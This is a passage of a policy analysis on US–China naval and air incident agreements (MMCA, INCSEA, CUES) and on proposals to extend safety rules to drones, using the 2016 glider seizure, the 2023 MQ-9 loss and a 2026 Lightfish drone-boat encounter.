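President Xi agreed to reopen military channels when he met President Biden near San Francisco in November 2023. In January 2024 Aquilino said that Chinese jets seemed to have stopped their risky approaches to American aircraft since that summit. The MMCA talks resumed only in April (Baldor, 2024, *US-Chinese military talks resume on safety in the air and at sea*). If Aquilino was right, the flying improved before the talks restarted, which suggests the change came from a decision in Beijing.

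The two militaries have since met twice a year. Their public accounts show that they want different things from the meetings. After the April 2025 session in Shanghai, the Americans said it was about reducing unsafe conduct by Chinese forces, while the Chinese said they had complained about American "reconnaissance, surveys and high-intensity drills" near China, according to AP's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security*. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) described the purpose of the meeting in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May 2026 as "reducing the risk of unsafe and unprofessional encounters". The Chinese navy agreed that good communication prevents miscalculation but also opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment", according to *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026).

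The latest session of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement working group ran from 18 to 20 November 2026 in Shanghai. The delegations reviewed a year of activity under the Rules of Behavior memorandum, discussed safety measures and agreed topics for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026), which relays the Chinese navy's statement.

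Neither the American account of the May session nor the Chinese navy's statements on the two 2026 sessions mentions uncrewed craft. These notices are only a few sentences long, and the delegates may have discussed drones privately or put them on the unpublished agenda for 2027. But the two militaries have not said that they have begun adapting their rules to drones. Chinese commentators do raise the subject. In June, an expert quoted by Global Times listed the growing American use of uncrewed platforms among the things that could destabilise the region.

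### Beijing's objection to the surveillance itself

Chinese officials generally see American surveillance near their coast as the cause of the danger. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, the defence minister, Li Shangfu, asked why foreign ships and jets were operating so close to China at all, and told other militaries to "mind your own business" (Yeo, 2023, *China's defense minister defends country's response to 'provocation'*). On this view, rules for safer encounters leave that cause in place, and may even make things worse by making surveillance safer for the Americans.

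Redden and Saunders explain that China sincerely holds this view because the missions gather details of its submarines and air defences that would be useful in a war, and because they revive memories of the century in which foreign powers forced their way into the country. The United States regards the same missions as routine and legal, and as a way to reduce uncertainty about a military that discloses little.

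The legal dispute is over what a foreign military may do in an exclusive economic zone. China argues that surveillance there is a hostile act and violates the Law of the Sea convention's provisions reserving the sea for "peaceful purposes". The United States replies, in an argument Pedrozo sets out at length, that the convention gives the coastal state control over resources, marine research and the environment, and leaves other states their high-seas freedoms. It restricts intelligence gathering only for ships passing through the territorial sea. Tommy Koh, the president of the conference that finished the text, said that the convention does not clearly state whether military activities are allowed, but that the negotiators generally understood that they would be.

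The American reading is the stronger one, and all but a handful of countries share it, although Brazil and India have also registered reservations. At least one of Pedrozo's arguments for it fails. He says that the UN Security Council reaffirmed the legality of peacetime spying in 1960, when it refused to condemn an American U-2 spy plane as an aggressor. But the U-2 was shot down deep inside Soviet territory, where its flight was plainly unlawful, and the vote showed only that the Council would not call the flight aggression. Washington's position is also weaker because the United States has never joined the convention it relies on.

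### Does the Soviet case transfer?

Pedrozo considers this legal dispute the main reason not to copy INCSEA. He argues that the superpowers could agree on how their forces should behave because they already agreed on access, whereas Washington and Beijing do not. The Americans and Soviets kept their agreement going despite a dispute over access off Crimea, which partly answers his argument. But that dispute concerned a narrow belt of water outside INCSEA's scope, while the Chinese one covers the waters where most of the encounters happen.

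Pedrozo also predicted that Beijing would use any negotiation to demand minimum distances from its coast, and then push for fewer flights and finally none. This has not happened so far. The Rules of Behavior memorandum and its air annex, which the two sides negotiated after he wrote, set no minimum distance from China's coast.

Pedrozo's argument about the fleets has held up least well. In 2012 he counted 102 American surface warships to China's 75, and eleven aircraft carriers to none. He thought an agreement would give a coastal navy undeserved prestige and help it win a bigger budget. China now has three carriers and plans nine by 2035, according to the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, as quoted by the China specialist Andrew Erickson. It also has a military facility operating at Ream in Cambodia. CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific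 in 2025* found that the two carriers then in service spent nearly twice as many days in 2025 as in 2024 beyond the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Philippines. China's navy still has a smaller worldwide presence than the Soviet fleet had in 1972. But refusing an agreement did not keep it small, and the Soviet Navy was not really the US Navy's equal either.

Pedrozo thought China might adopt the American view of the law once its navy operated farther from home, just as Moscow accepted the American view of innocent passage in 1989. Chinese practice has moved in that direction. In 2014 a Chinese intelligence ship watched an American-led exercise off Hawaii, and the US Navy treated its presence as lawful. But China's navy complained about close-in reconnaissance in June 2026, which shows that Beijing's stated position has not changed.

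Civilian proxies seem a smaller obstacle to an agreement now than in 2012, when the problem looked overwhelming. Most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from fisheries and ocean-survey agencies, which did not report to the defence ministry, and then from cargo ships and trawlers. An agreement between navies would have covered none of them. China has since merged several of these agencies into a coast guard and, in 2018, put it under military command, so a new agreement could include it more easily. The US Coast Guard already attends the MMCA talks. Fishing boats remain a gap, but the Decatur and Chung-Hoon incidents and the 180 intercepts all involved regular Chinese forces, which existing agreements cover.

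The COLREGs have not been enough, since ships kept cutting across each other's bows, and they do not cover encounters between two aircraft in flight. Pedrozo could fairly reply that CUES and the memorandum did not stop the incidents either. Redden and Saunders reached the same diagnosis in 2012, when navies had only an earlier version of CUES and the memorandum did not yet exist. They argued that the rules for ships were adequate and that the problem was China's motive for ignoring them. They describe Chinese harassment as what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which one side raises the risk of an accident so that the other will back off. A Chinese officer told American counterparts in 2011 that his side cared about its people's safety but "we care about national security more". Redden and Saunders's diagnosis has held up well since 2014.

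Two of Pedrozo's other objections are weaker. He lists promises that China has broken elsewhere, for example by conducting surveys in Japan's zone without the notice that a 2001 agreement required. This is a reason to expect violations, but the Soviets violated INCSEA too, and the annual reviews existed to deal with that. He also says that a Cold War agreement would brand China an adversary. But Zhou Bo, who has complained about American reconnaissance, has called for an accord modeled on INCSEA, so evidently not everyone in Beijing objects to that label.

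### Who gives the orders, and who signs

Winkler (2023), writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, acknowledges that the existing texts already contain most of INCSEA and considers why they have worked less well. One reason is publicity, since each side now tends to learn of an alleged offence from social media instead of in a private review. This could be reversed. The Pentagon released its videos while China was refusing to meet, and the MMCA, like INCSEA, provides for confidential reviews. The Chinese navy said that the November 2025 MMCA session reviewed "typical cases" of encounters, but did not publish them (CGTN, 2025).

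Winkler's second reason is that INCSEA was an agreement between governments, while the US–China texts are only between defence ministries. Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contacts. Winkler therefore proposes an agreement between governments, to be concluded at a summit. This would make breaking off contacts more embarrassing but would not prevent it, because the Chinese government itself decided on the 2022 cancellation and announced it through its foreign ministry.

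The most serious difficulty is that the risky conduct may be Chinese policy. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to succeed Aquilino, said in 2023 that he believed Chinese crews had "been directed to be more aggressive". In its annual report that year, the Pentagon called the intercepts "a centralized and concerted campaign" to change American operations. Both judgements come from one party to the dispute, but the apparent halt after the 2023 summit fits them, since recklessness by individual pilots would not have stopped all at once.

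Deliberate pressure does not rule out an agreement, though. Much of the Soviet harassment before 1972 was deliberate too, and it declined once Moscow wanted it to. Rules can also limit how a government applies pressure. A Chinese fighter that shadows an American plane from 500 feet sends much the same message as one at 15 feet, with far less risk of another pilot dying. Beijing might accept such a limit if it wants the Americans to feel watched, but it has no reason to if it wants them to feel endangered.

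### Changing China's incentives

Redden and Saunders identify three things that led Moscow to negotiate: fear that an incident could escalate, surveillance that both sides carried out on a similar scale, and improving relations. In 2012 they found all three too weak in the Chinese case, but thought this might change in ten to fifteen years. That period is now ending. China's surveillance reaches further than it did, and relations have warmed. President Trump visited China in May 2026 and met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the MMCA delegates were in session. The joint declaration they issued that day with President Putin promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but contains nothing on encounters at sea or in the air, as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) shows. But there is little public sign that Chinese leaders fear escalation from a collision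 as much as the Soviets did.

Redden and Saunders suggest ways to change Beijing's calculation rather than wait for it to change. Washington could tie its tolerance of Chinese intelligence gathering elsewhere to China's tolerance of American flights, or build habits of cooperation far from China, as the two navies did against pirates in the Gulf of Aden. It could publicise violations steadily, though this would conflict with the privacy Winkler wants. It could also harass Chinese ships in return, but Redden and Saunders warn that this might establish the restrictions on navigation that the United States opposes.

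Redden and Saunders's most practical idea is to vary the number of surveillance flights according to what China offers. Beijing objects to the flights far more than to how the encounters are conducted, so fewer flights would be the concession it would value most. Redden and Saunders deliberately leave open how much intelligence the United States would lose, which makes it hard to judge whether the trade is worth making. Washington did not have to make such a trade to get the 1972 agreement.

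## Uncrewed encounters and proposals to extend the rules

In December 2016, a Chinese naval ship launched a small boat and took an American underwater glider, a slow-moving drone that measures ocean conditions such as temperature and salinity. USNS Bowditch, the survey ship that a Chinese frigate had ordered away in 2001, was recovering the glider about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. The Pentagon said that the Bowditch radioed to ask for it back, and that the Chinese crew acknowledged the call but ignored the request. Washington called the glider a sovereign vessel, which no other state may seize. The Chinese defence ministry said the crew had found an unidentified device and removed it to protect passing ships. China returned the glider five days later.

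Shugart (2024) notes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the 2014 Rules of Behavior memorandum already included a rule that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without explicit consent. But Shugart reads the memorandum's definitions as leaving out uncrewed warships, and on that reading China could take the glider without breaking the rule.

The same gap mattered over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023, when a Russian fighter struck an American MQ-9, a large remotely piloted surveillance aircraft, and the Americans lost it. Russian pilots had dumped fuel and flown in front of the drone. Moscow denied that the aircraft had touched. Shugart argues that these maneuvers would have violated INCSEA if the MQ-9 had carried a crew, but also doubts, in the same CNAS report, that any agreement would have prevented the collision, because nothing stops a state that wants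 to break its word. If INCSEA had covered the MQ-9, the Americans could have protested a specific violation afterwards, but this would not have saved the aircraft.

Washington and Moscow had agreed rules for drones once before. On 20 October 2015, three weeks after Russia began bombing in Syria, their defence ministries signed a flight-safety memorandum that covered both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It provided for set radio frequencies and a communication line on the ground. Rival militaries can therefore include drones in a safety agreement when they need one. Washington and Moscow needed one because, unlike the United States and China, both were flying combat missions in the same crowded airspace. The memorandum did not stop Russian pilots from later harassing MQ-9s over Syria too, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*.

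### The Lightfish and the destroyer

On 16 June 2026 a Lightfish drone boat approached a Chinese Type 052D guided-missile destroyer about 105 kilometres northwest of Luzon, inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. The boat is 12 feet long, costs about $240,000 and belongs to Seasats, a small Californian company that gave the boat's video to Reuters. Reuters identified the destroyer from its deck layout and mast and took the date from the video file, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026). The position comes from Seasats' data.

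Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Chinese Destroyer's Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement*, give the distance as about 73 miles (117 kilometres) and the date as 15 June. The dates agree, because the evening of 15 June on the American west coast was already 16 June off Luzon. Mike Flanigan, the head of Seasats, told them the boat tracked the destroyer on radar from about ten nautical miles and came within several hundred metres of it. The destroyer changed course and seemed to be observing the boat. Altman and Rogoway call the course change evasive action, but Flanigan said the company did not know what the crew intended, and the ship hardly moves in the videos.

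The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it was not familiar with the encounter. On 30 July, the day after the Reuters story, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning warned "relevant parties" against dangerous approaches to Chinese naval vessels, to prevent unintended incidents. Mao added that the Chinese military always complies with international law, according to Xinhua's *China warns against dangerous approaches to naval vessels* (2026). The defence ministry was blunter on 27 August. Its spokesman, Senior Colonel Zhang Xiaogang, said that China had the "little moves" of those involved fully in hand, and that anyone who crossed the line and played with fire would bear the consequences. The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) reported the reply in *美1艘无人艇近距离拍摄中国军舰，国防部回应* (2026), and the Communist Party's main newspaper, 人民日报 (People's Daily), listed it among the briefing's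 highlights in *国防部：菲方应尽快拖走非法“坐滩”的57号舰* (2026).

Mao talked about preventing accidents and Zhang made a threat, but neither said how close is too close. Both were also defending a Chinese warship operating in another country's exclusive economic zone, although Beijing objects when American ships do the same off China. The Philippine embassy alluded to this when it reminded "all parties" to avoid escalation, especially if they were trespassing in the Philippines' zone.

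### Applying INCSEA's rules to the Lightfish

An agreement like INCSEA would have done little for either side that day. INCSEA doesn't cover vessels without naval crews, and the Lightfish was an uncrewed civilian boat. The 1973 protocol might have barred the destroyer from making a mock attack on the boat, but it places no duties on civilian craft. The boat's only duties came from Seasats' own rules and, if a 12-foot craft that carries only equipment counts as a vessel, from the COLREGs. Flanigan says that drone boats should follow the COLREGs "wherever possible" and should always keep out of the way of vessels with people aboard. The second rule is stricter than the COLREGs, but the company can change it at any time.

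Seasats has a team that watches the traffic around its boats, and Flanigan said the team received an alert immediately. The team could have answered a radio call from the destroyer only if the boat was able to relay it, and neither Reuters nor Altman and Rogoway report that the destroyer tried to call. The team could have seen a flag or lamp signal only through the boat's camera, and somebody ashore would have had to know the code.

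It was harder for the captain to work out what the boat was for. INCSEA forbids simulated attacks, which it describes by visible signs such as aiming a gun or missile launcher at the other ship. A drone boat full of explosives attacks by steering at its target, without aiming a weapon, so from the ship's bridge an attack can look the same as an approach to take a closer look until very late. Ukrainian drone boats have struck Russian warships in the Black Sea in this way, and a Houthi one hit a Saudi frigate in 2017. Altman and Rogoway point out that a flag, a painted name or an AIS signal (the identity that ships broadcast automatically) does not prove who controls a boat or whether it is friendly.

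The destroyer's crew could at least see that the Lightfish was small and slow. A faster boat would have left them less time to react and given them more reason to shoot. INCSEA's phrase "well clear" is little help here, because a distance that is ample for avoiding a collision with a 12-foot boat may be far too short for stopping one that carries a bomb. Rules for drone boats would need a numerical limit, either a minimum distance from warships or a maximum speed when approaching them.

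The Chinese navy would have complained to the American naval attaché in Beijing, who would have passed the complaint to the US Navy, and the US Navy could have replied that the boat was not its own. Seasats discussed the encounter with the American military, though Flanigan would not give details. No private Chinese complaint is publicly known. Beijing's only known response was to answer reporters' questions at least six weeks after the event, once the company had published its video.

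At a yearly review, officers could still have compared the destroyer's radar record with the boat's video and agreed how far such a boat should stay away. The US Navy cannot discipline a private company's operators, but Seasats has recently won more than $100 million in US government contracts, and Washington could write a minimum approach distance into such contracts.

### If the US Navy had owned the boat

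Naval ownership would have settled who was responsible. CUES would probably have covered the boat as a naval auxiliary rather than a warship, but INCSEA's definitions would still have excluded it. The person watching the screen would have been under orders to answer a call. A Chinese complaint to the attaché would have reached the boat's owner, and the annual review could have led to a correction. INCSEA depended on the habits of individual captains, whereas a navy can change the behaviour of all its drone boats of one type by updating their software. Seizing the boat would also have been more serious, because Washington would have claimed the same immunity it claimed for the glider.

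But a US Navy boat would have been more alarming. On 12 July 2026, less than four weeks after the encounter, the US military used drone boats as strike weapons in combat for the first time, against Iran. That summer the Navy also used one to attack the retired assault ship Peleliu in an exercise. A Chinese captain who knows that an approaching boat belongs to the US Navy knows whom to blame but not what the boat is about to do, and now has more reason to fear it than if it belonged to a company selling cameras and sonar.

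### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue in a CNAS report (2021) that if an autonomous craft fires on a country's forces, that country cannot tell whether political leaders ordered the attack or the software malfunctioned. They concede that this is partly an old problem, since governments have always had imperfect control of their own officers. Autonomy makes it worse because leaders who change their minds cannot recall a craft without a working communications link.

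Horowitz and Scharre set out several confidence-building measures for militaries that use AI. States would agree on rules of the road for autonomous craft, mark each craft to show how autonomous it is, and keep autonomous craft out of some areas. A direct channel would let militaries ask about each other's drones and explain in advance how their own would behave. Horowitz and Scharre offered these measures as ideas for further research and did not recommend any particular one.

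Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) has since renewed the case for an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on INCSEA. The agreement would mainly be a forum where countries share information about deployed military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on the US–China maritime talks. It would help after an accident, when a government would find it hard to prove that the cause was faulty software rather than intent. Rivals might believe that explanation more readily if they had already been exchanging information. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime and thinks INCSEA itself reduced risk only mildly.

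This is a sensible plan for malfunctions, but most of the known encounters were not malfunctions. The Russian pilots flew at the MQ-9 on purpose, the Chinese crew took the glider on purpose, and the Lightfish apparently worked as its owner intended. Sharing information would not have changed much in any of these cases. It also carries a risk that INCSEA did not. As Horowitz acknowledges, explaining how an AI system behaves may reveal its capabilities or help a rival improve its own.

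### Shugart's sequence

Shugart's plan is closer to the 1972 agreement, since it consists mostly of rules of conduct. It has three steps:

1. The United States declares that it will apply the 2014 and 2015 memoranda and CUES to uncrewed vessels and aircraft. Allies and partners that follow CUES, such as Japan, Australia, the Philippines and Indonesia, make matching declarations about the code. The declaration reserves a right to suspend all this at any time.
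2. Washington and Beijing use their existing maritime talks to make small amendments that extend the current texts to uncrewed craft. Both say that they will follow existing international guidance as far as practicable until the shipping and aviation agencies revise it.
3. The two countries negotiate wider measures, including a way to signal that a craft has "gone rogue" and areas where drones would operate only unarmed.

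Under the wording CNAS suggests for the third step, the two sides would provide working radio frequencies "as feasible" and avoid "blinding" the navigation and collision-avoidance sensors of uncrewed craft, or their control and communication systems. Their uncrewed aircraft would minimise hazards to other aircraft. No uncrewed craft would "carry, deploy, or employ nuclear weapons". Either side could exempt its uncrewed craft from every rule except the nuclear one "for as long as required".

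The clause on blinding fills a gap. Under the 2014 memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people, but the memorandum does not cover dazzling a drone's camera or jamming its link, as Shugart notes. The exemption is harder to defend. It would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would also let either navy drop the rules as soon as relations soured, and INCSEA was most useful when relations were bad.

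Shugart told Breaking Defense that a unilateral declaration would concede little, because the United States would probably program its drones to follow the rules anyway. Shugart added that it would frame the debate in American terms and put pressure on Beijing, but acknowledged that China might instead become more suspicious because the United States had moved first. If American drones would follow the rules regardless, the declaration's practical effect would be to let Chinese captains know what to expect from them. That would be useful, but Chinese crews would still be as free as before to jam the drones or pull them out of the sea.

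### What each side could check

Shugart wants the rules to concentrate on things that the other side can see for itself, since a rule that nobody can check breeds suspicion when trust is low. The division in the CNAS report has consequences for the proposals:

| Feature of an uncrewed craft | Can the other side check it? | Proposal that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and everyday conduct | Yes, if it can observe the craft | Rules on distance and safe handling |
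| Lights, markings and broadcast identity | Yes, by looking and comparing with other sensors | Standard signals |
| Visible weapons | For some craft | Areas for unarmed drones only |
| Remote or autonomous control | Not readily | Marking the degree of autonomy |
| Owner and operator | Not readily | Sending complaints to the right government |
| Programmed response to an attack or close approach | Not readily | Limits on when a drone may fire |
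| Nuclear weapons on board | Not readily | The nuclear ban |

Horowitz and Scharre's autonomy markings do badly on this test because outsiders can see a marking but can't tell whether it is true. Horowitz admits that autonomy "is not directly observable". Shugart's own nuclear ban fails too, although it is the one rule from which neither side could exempt itself. The "gone rogue" signal has a related weakness, because a government could send it after a deliberate provocation and blame the software.

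Rules on distance and handling are much easier to verify. They are also the closest to INCSEA, which needed no inspectors because the other navy was there to see any violation. This matters with China because, as CNAS explains, citing the China specialist Tong Zhao, Beijing tends to think verification favours the stronger party and to want trust before verification. It also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones, which supports Shugart's suggestion of developing the rules in the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, where CUES came from.

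### The tabletop exercise

Shugart tested the proposals in a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based simulation in which players act as the parties to a crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, helped design it and bring together the players, whom Breaking Defense describes as experts but does not name. In the scenario, set six years in the future, Chinese forces moved into disputed waters and airspace, the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both sides deployed large numbers of drones in the air, on the surface and under water.

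The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused them, or accepted them and then cheated. They were less hopeful about a full crisis, when the two sides might set the measures aside and use drones as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a way to show resolve that is less dangerous than risking a crewed ship.

An exercise like this is a good way to find ambiguities in the rules and learn whether American commanders would find them a burden. The conclusion about acting alone depends chiefly on what the United States would give up by adopting the measures, so it is more credible than the prediction about a crisis, which also depends on how Beijing would behave. Neither Shugart nor Breaking Defense mentions any Chinese officials among the players, and experts who play China can only act on their own theory of China. Soviet motives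 remain uncertain after fifty years for much the same reason.

### Whether drones lower the stakes

Governments like drones partly because drones are expendable, and this may be the biggest obstacle to rules that protect them. Altman and Rogoway observe that in times of tension an adversary will shoot at a drone when it would not shoot at a crewed aircraft, and they think warships may come to destroy intrusive drone boats routinely. If so, neither navy has much reason to agree to such rules, because each would rather risk losing some of its own drones than give up the option of attacking the other side's.

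Shugart accepts that drones will invite more harassment, but argues that this could make war less likely because drones would act as a "pressure-release valve". Two governments could test each other, and even destroy each other's equipment, without the deaths that make it hard to back down.

Past losses give this argument some support. China returned the glider within a week. The United States responded to the loss of the MQ-9 with protests and a call between defence ministers. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump approved air strikes but called them off as disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. This case is less reassuring than the other two because the loss of one drone nearly led to air strikes.

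In all of those cases, however, the drone was the target. When a drone approaches a destroyer, the destroyer's crew is at risk, and its captain has a strong reason to fire early because a mistake would destroy only an uncrewed boat. Early fire may be tolerable with a lone Lightfish. It is much more dangerous if a crewed American ship is close by and its captain has to decide whether the Chinese gunfire is meant for the drone.

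It would therefore make sense to separate rules that protect crews from rules that protect drones. Both navies have sailors to protect and would gain from a minimum distance between uncrewed boats and crewed ships, and from a radio frequency on which someone must answer. Neither rule would stop a navy from harassing the other's drones, so governments could still use harassment as the valve that Shugart describes. The most likely American objection is the same as in 1972, that a fixed distance would hamper intelligence collection. That objection is weaker for drone boats, because it is easier for an owner to fit better sensors than for a ship's captain to be sure the boat carries no explosives.
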